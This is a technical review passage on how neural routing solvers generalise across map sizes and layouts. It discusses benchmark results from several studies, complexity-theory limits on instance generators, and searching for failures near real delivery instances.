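A test set can differ from the training maps in size, layout or both. If both change at once, the average does not show which change made the tours worse. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, published in September 2026, can separate the two effects because it tests the four networks from the rotation tests on seven layouts at six sizes, from 20 to 1,000 cities. All four were trained on uniform 100-city maps, and each built one tour per map without extra search. The table shows average gaps, in percent, for two layouts and two sizes, with two retrained networks at the bottom.

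| Network | Uniform, 100 cities | Clustered, 100 | Uniform, 1,000 | Clustered, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2C-Insert | 0.46 | 1.06 | 4.51 | 9.45 |
| LEHD | 0.57 | 1.49 | 3.21 | 9.58 |
| POMO | 0.85 | 7.00 | 51.84 | 66.42 |
| Kool and colleagues | 4.35 | 41.40 | 34.82 | 75.53 |
| LEHD, trained on clusters | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1.76 | 2.76 |
| POMO, trained on clusters | 3.18 | 2.61 | 36.95 | 37.36 |

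POMO's gap grows by 51 percentage points when the number of uniform cities rises from 100 to 1,000, but by only 6 when 100 cities are clustered. For the network of Kool and colleagues, clustering adds slightly more than size (37 points against 30). LEHD performs fairly well under either change alone, but the two effects compound. Clustering multiplies its gap by 2.6 and the larger size multiplies it by 5.6. Together these factors would give a gap of 8.4%, and the measured gap on large clustered maps is 9.58%. A test of only one kind of shift would miss most of the increase in LEHD's gap.

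POMO can also do worse on maps smaller than those it trained on. On uniform maps, its gap is 5.27% with 20 cities, 0.87% with 50 and 4.22% with 200, so it does best near its training size. The effect is much stronger for delivery routes with limited vehicle capacity, where POMO's gap on clustered customers falls from 72% with 20 customers to 14% with 50. Conventional solvers handle problems this small easily, so the problems' inherent difficulty doesn't explain POMO's large gaps.

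Retraining LEHD on clustered maps makes it slightly worse than the original on uniform maps with 100 or 200 cities but better on those with 500 or 1,000. The researchers hypothesise that it learned to treat a large map as several smaller ones. POMO shows the same crossover, although even the retrained version has a gap of about 37% at 1,000 cities.

The generators for some layouts probably had different settings at different sizes, since size alone can hardly explain the results. All four original networks do worse on uniform maps with 200 cities than with 100, but better on the larger "expansion" maps, where LEHD's gap falls from 5.16% to 1.52%. "Implosion" maps are almost as easy as uniform ones at 100 cities but much harder at 200, where the network of Kool and colleagues has a gap of 17.8% on them and 8.2% on uniform maps. Different settings might affect the clustered maps too, so the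 uniform columns are the cleanest evidence about size.

The seven-layout study also includes two checks that need no reference solution, so they can be used on maps too large to solve. A shortest tour never crosses itself and visits the boundary cities in order, so a tour that breaks either rule is too long. But the boundary rule is a poor guide to how much too long. On 1,000-city expansion maps, the network of Kool and colleagues never broke it and still had an average gap of 30%. LEHD broke it on 48% of clustered 500-city maps, but its average gap there was only 5.4%.

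### Library maps in three size groups

Ba and colleagues argue that the usual tests of routing networks are too easy. Most use uniform maps at a few fixed sizes, and some results come from a separate model for each size. Their test instead runs one trained model on 228 tour problems: 81 from TSPLIB, 27 maps of towns in various countries, 98 circuit layouts and 22 artificial clustered maps. Every network uses greedy decoding, with no beam search and usually no local search. A run counts as a failure if it exhausts the available memory, takes more than ten hours or returns a tour more than twice as long as the best one known.

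The table shows average gaps in percent, with the number of maps solved in brackets. Random insertion is a hand-written rule that takes the cities in random order and inserts each where it lengthens the tour least. BQ and L2R build tours city by city, while DRHG repeatedly removes and rebuilds parts of a complete tour.

| Method | Under 1,000 cities (69 maps) | 1,000 to 10,000 (109 maps) | 10,000 to 100,000 (50 maps) |
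|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 25.29 (69) | 26.66 (109) | 25.01 (50) |
| Random insertion | 10.60 (69) | 15.32 (109) | 16.37 (50) |
| BQ | 5.00 (68) | 19.03 (92) | 52.00 (4) |
| LEHD | 4.85 (69) | 20.13 (106) | 49.35 (11) |
| L2R | 5.89 (69) | 9.22 (109) | 8.52 (50) |
| DRHG | 0.10 (69) | 1.46 (109) | 4.46 (50) |

The nearest-neighbour rule is a useful baseline because it has no training distribution. Its gap stays near 25% in all three groups, so the larger maps are not harder for every method. As the maps grow, LEHD's gap goes from far smaller than the rule's to about twice as large, and LEHD solves only 11 of the 50 largest maps.

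The 49.35% is an average over those 11 maps and leaves out the 39 failures. Averaging only the solved maps can reverse a ranking. Over all three groups, BQ has a lower average gap than LEHD (14.0% against 16.2%), but it solved 164 maps and LEHD solved 186. Most of BQ's extra failures were on the larger maps, where its gaps are highest. If every failure counts as a gap of 100%, BQ's average becomes 38% and LEHD's 32%. The 100% is arbitrary, since a program that runs out of memory has no gap to measure, so it is better to report both numbers, as the survey does.

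The three groups contain different kinds of map, so they don't isolate the effect of size. On uniform maps with 1,000 cities, LEHD's gap is 3.1% in the survey and 3.2% in the seven-layout study, but it averages 20% on library maps of 1,000 to 10,000 cities. Some of that increase must come from layout and some from the larger maps in the library group. The results are also slightly optimistic, because Ba and colleagues tried every published version of each network on the test maps and reported the best.

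The survey's advice and Li and Zhang's diagnosis can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Li and Zhang blame failures on too strong a preference for near cities. Ba and colleagues found that networks with distance information built in, such as L2R, coped better with shifted maps, and they recommend adding more of it to some other designs. On the library maps that Li and Zhang measured, at least 75% of cities are next to their nearest neighbour on the shortest tour, but on their two-row test maps the share can be as low as 6%. A preference for near cities helps on the library maps and may hurt on the two-row maps, so a developer who tunes a network on library averages could make its worst case worse without noticing.

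### FrontierCO

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 learned solvers with leading conventional ones on eight problems, giving each solver an hour per instance. Every problem has an easy set, which conventional solvers now handle well, and a hard set, which includes instances whose optimum is unknown. The learned solver LEHD, which had a gap of 0.72% on a standard benchmark in earlier work, had a gap of 10% on the easy tour problems and 77% on the hard ones.

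These figures are not comparable with the survey's, because Feng and colleagues use a different gap, which for tours is

primal gap = (cost − best known cost) / cost.

A tour twice as long as the best one therefore scores 50% instead of 100%. A failure scores 100%, which no valid tour can reach. The hard set has 19 maps, so 14 failures and an average of 13% on the other five would produce LEHD's 77%. Some failures certainly happened because LEHD was too slow. The largest map has 10 million cities, so LEHD must run its network 10 million times to build one tour, and it returned nothing within the hour.

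The benchmark's stated aim is to test solvers on problems with real-world structure, but its hard travelling salesman problems are artificial maps with at least 10,000 cities, so they mostly test how well solvers handle size. The easy set, 29 TSPLIB maps with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, is probably the better guide to practical use.

"Hard" in this benchmark means hard for conventional solvers, and learned solvers may not agree. In the independent-set problem, which is to find the largest set of unlinked nodes, the leading heuristic KaMIS had a gap of 1.5% on the easy graphs and 2.7% on the hard ones. The neural solver SDDS went the other way, from 11.9% to 5.2%, and a related solver called DiffUCO also did better on the hard graphs. The likely reason is that both had trained on graphs from a random model called RB, and the hard graphs come from the same model. The easy graphs come from an unrelated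 collection, so for these networks they are the larger shift. (FrontierCO lists the largest easy graph as having 7,995,464 nodes, but graphs in that collection have at most 4,000. The figure is exactly twice the number of links in the benchmark's version of one of them, C4000.5.)

Averages also don't show how failures are distributed. FunSearch had an average gap of 42% on the 20 easy instances of the dominating-set problem, with a standard deviation of 49 points. (A dominating set is a group of nodes such that every other node is linked to at least one of them.) Gaps of 100% on eight instances and about 3% on the other twelve would give almost exactly this average and spread. In that case, a user would want to know what distinguishes the eight, and a search for hard instances could start from them.

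Some results in FrontierCO favour learned solvers. Feng and colleagues ran the local search 2-opt with and without the network DIFUSCO. On the easy tours, the gap was 4.2% with the network and 20.1% without it, so the network still helped a great deal on unfamiliar maps. LKH had a gap of 0.03%.

FunSearch also beat HGS, a strong conventional heuristic, on the hard delivery problems, which have up to 30,000 customers. It had developed its code on 15 artificial problems with at most 500 customers, so the code held up under a large shift. But in Ba and colleagues' survey, which included the same ten delivery problems, HGS had a gap of 7.9% on the six largest, while a newer heuristic, AILS-II, had a gap of 1.6%. Beating HGS is therefore less impressive at this size. These experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could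 write.

### Why generated test sets can be too easy

Changing the generator does not guarantee a test as hard as the full problem. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, an efficient generator of labelled instances of an NP-hard problem samples only from an easier part of the problem.

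The theorem is about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a formula is satisfiable. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow only polynomially with the size of the instance. For SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that no method of proof gives short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. A question is NP-hard if every question in NP can be quickly translated into it. If any NP-hard question were in coNP, the two classes would be equal.

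The proof uses the generator's own random choices as evidence.

1. Suppose a generator turns random bits into an instance and its correct answer in polynomial time. It can only read polynomially many bits in that time.
2. Take an instance that it can output with the answer "yes". The bits that produce it are a short proof, because anyone can run the generator on them and check that the same instance comes out with a "yes". The same works for "no".
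3. If the generator could output every instance, every answer would have a short proof, and the question would belong to both NP and coNP.
4. For an NP-hard question, that would make NP equal to coNP. So if the classes differ, the generator must miss some instances.

A simple generator for SAT shows how this can make a test misleading. To make a satisfiable formula, it picks an assignment and adds random clauses that the assignment satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable one, it starts with a small contradiction, such as (a) and (not a), and adds random clauses around it. A network that only learned to spot small contradictions could score 100% on these formulas. It would still fail on unsatisfiable formulas whose contradiction involves hundreds of clauses, which this generator would never produce. Yehuda and colleagues studied a similar database problem, deciding whether every result of one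 query must also be a result of another. Common ways of generating training data for this problem gave biased sets that made a network look more accurate than it was.

Easier instances can still be difficult, however. The hard independent-set graphs in FrontierCO come from a generator that hides an optimal set in each graph, so the answer is known in advance. KaMIS still fell 2.7% short of the best known answers on average.

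### The two conditions in the theorem

Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only generators that supply correct labels. Without labels, completeness is trivial to achieve, because a program that reads random bits as coordinates can output every possible map, up to rounding. The theorem therefore does not limit the training data of networks that need no labels, such as the one by Kool and colleagues.

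The practical difficulty remains because a uniform generator, although it can produce a two-row map, almost never will. The chance that 50 cities placed uniformly at random all land in the thin strip between the two rows of Li and Zhang's example is less than 1 in 10⁶⁵, and evenly spaced rows are even less likely. Even a training run of 128 million maps, like the one described earlier for 50-city tours, is unlikely to contain anything similar.

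The theorem also requires the generator to be efficient, so it does not apply to a program that labels its output with an exact solver, which may take exponential time. NeuroSAT's training formulas were labelled this way, and researchers usually score tours on 100-city maps with an exact solver too. Exact labelling allows unbiased samples of small instances, but a different bias can appear with large ones, because a benchmark that accepts only instances with a proved optimum leaves out those that no solver could finish. FrontierCO's easy tour problems, for example, all have known optima.

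### Li and Zhang's theorem

Li and Zhang apply the same argument to nearest-neighbour density. Their theorem states that, for any limit δ between 0 and 1, no efficient generator can produce every map with a density of at most δ unless NP = coNP. In the proof, they state that deciding whether a map's density is at most δ is NP-hard, then use the generator's random bits as short proofs of both "yes" and "no" answers.

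The proof is incomplete in two places. Li and Zhang define a complete generator as one that can output every low-density map. The random bits that produce a map serve as a proof that it has low density, but the generator never outputs a high-density map, so there are no proofs for the "no" answers. For SAT, a generator that picks an assignment and adds only clauses that the assignment satisfies can efficiently produce every satisfiable formula. SAT is NP-hard, yet this generator does not make NP equal to coNP. The argument works only if the generator outputs every map, of high or low density, with the correct label.

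The argument also lacks a proof that deciding whether a map has low density is hard, though it probably is. Li and Zhang say that it is NP-hard because density depends on solving the travelling salesman problem, but a question can refer to the shortest tour and still be easy. Whether the shortest tour has more than ten legs, for example, depends only on the number of cities. A proof that the density question is coNP-hard, meaning that every question in coNP can be quickly translated into it, would fill both gaps. A generator of all low-density maps would put the density question in NP, and NP would then contain all of coNP.

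Li and Zhang's own generator of two-row variations can in principle produce any arrangement of cities, because it moves every city by a normally distributed amount, which has no upper limit. Their further conclusion that it cannot produce certain maps therefore does not follow. The theorem does not apply to this generator either, because it does not output the density of its maps. Its real limitation, like the uniform generator's, is that most kinds of map have a negligible chance of appearing.

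Even if the theorem were corrected, it would still be possible to find many useful failures. The theorem would rule out a complete generator, but an incomplete one could miss only a tiny share of maps, and a solver might do well on all of those. It also concerns growth with size and implies nothing about maps of any fixed size. The generator of two-row maps takes only a few lines of code, yet it exposed large failures in most of the networks tested.

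### Searching near real instances

The two tests can share the same data. Suppose a courier has records of 200 past delivery days. A shift test runs the network on all 200 and reports the average gap. A search can then start from those days and look for the worst gap among maps within a distance ε of at least one of them:

W(ε) = largest gap found on any map within ε of a recorded day.

The distance could be the number of addresses that differ. At ε = 0, W is the largest gap in the records. If W jumps from 3% to 40% when the search may replace five addresses, a small change to an ordinary day can make the network fail seriously. If W stays low until half of the addresses have changed, serious failures are far from ordinary days. RAISE already limits its attacks by distance, but it measures that distance from its training instances. When the changes consist of added addresses, the insertion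 rule from the attacks on solved maps sometimes gives the new optimum without solving the instance again.

W alone does not measure how likely the failure is, so it helps to also report the average gap on random maps within the same distance. If the search finds a gap of 40% while random changes average 2%, the bad maps are nearby but rare, and the courier might check each day's route against a second heuristic. If the random changes average 15%, the network is unfit for the job, and the search was hardly needed to show it.

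The worst instances in a fixed test set are also good starting points for a search. For example, making small changes to the library instance d198 would show whether Kool and colleagues' network fails so badly only on that exact arrangement of cities or also on many similar ones.

### Checking whether mined failures matter

A fixed test set can also help after a search has found failures, most simply by allowing a comparison between the failures and real instances. Many of the two-row maps that Li and Zhang used have far lower densities than any library map they measured. Averaging the gaps separately for test maps with densities above 0.75 would better indicate the practical risk, although maps with similar densities can still differ in other ways.

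Another check is to retrain the solver on the failures and test it on a shifted set not used in the search. Li and Zhang did this, with uneven results. With beam search, for example, TSP-Transformer's gap on the shifted maps fell from 24.9% to 1.7%, while TSP-GNN's rose from 8.7% to 9.4%. All of these test maps were artificial, so the experiment shows whether retraining helps on other layouts, but not whether that matters to a user.

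The library tests by Zhou and colleagues come closer to that. After basic adversarial training, POMO had a new failure on the library instance pr107. A developer who looked only at the attacked maps would have called the retraining a success. For a company with its own records, the obvious test set is a later period that neither the training nor the search has used, as in the Azure experiments. The search was useful if retraining on the failures it found improves the worst results in that period without raising the average gap.
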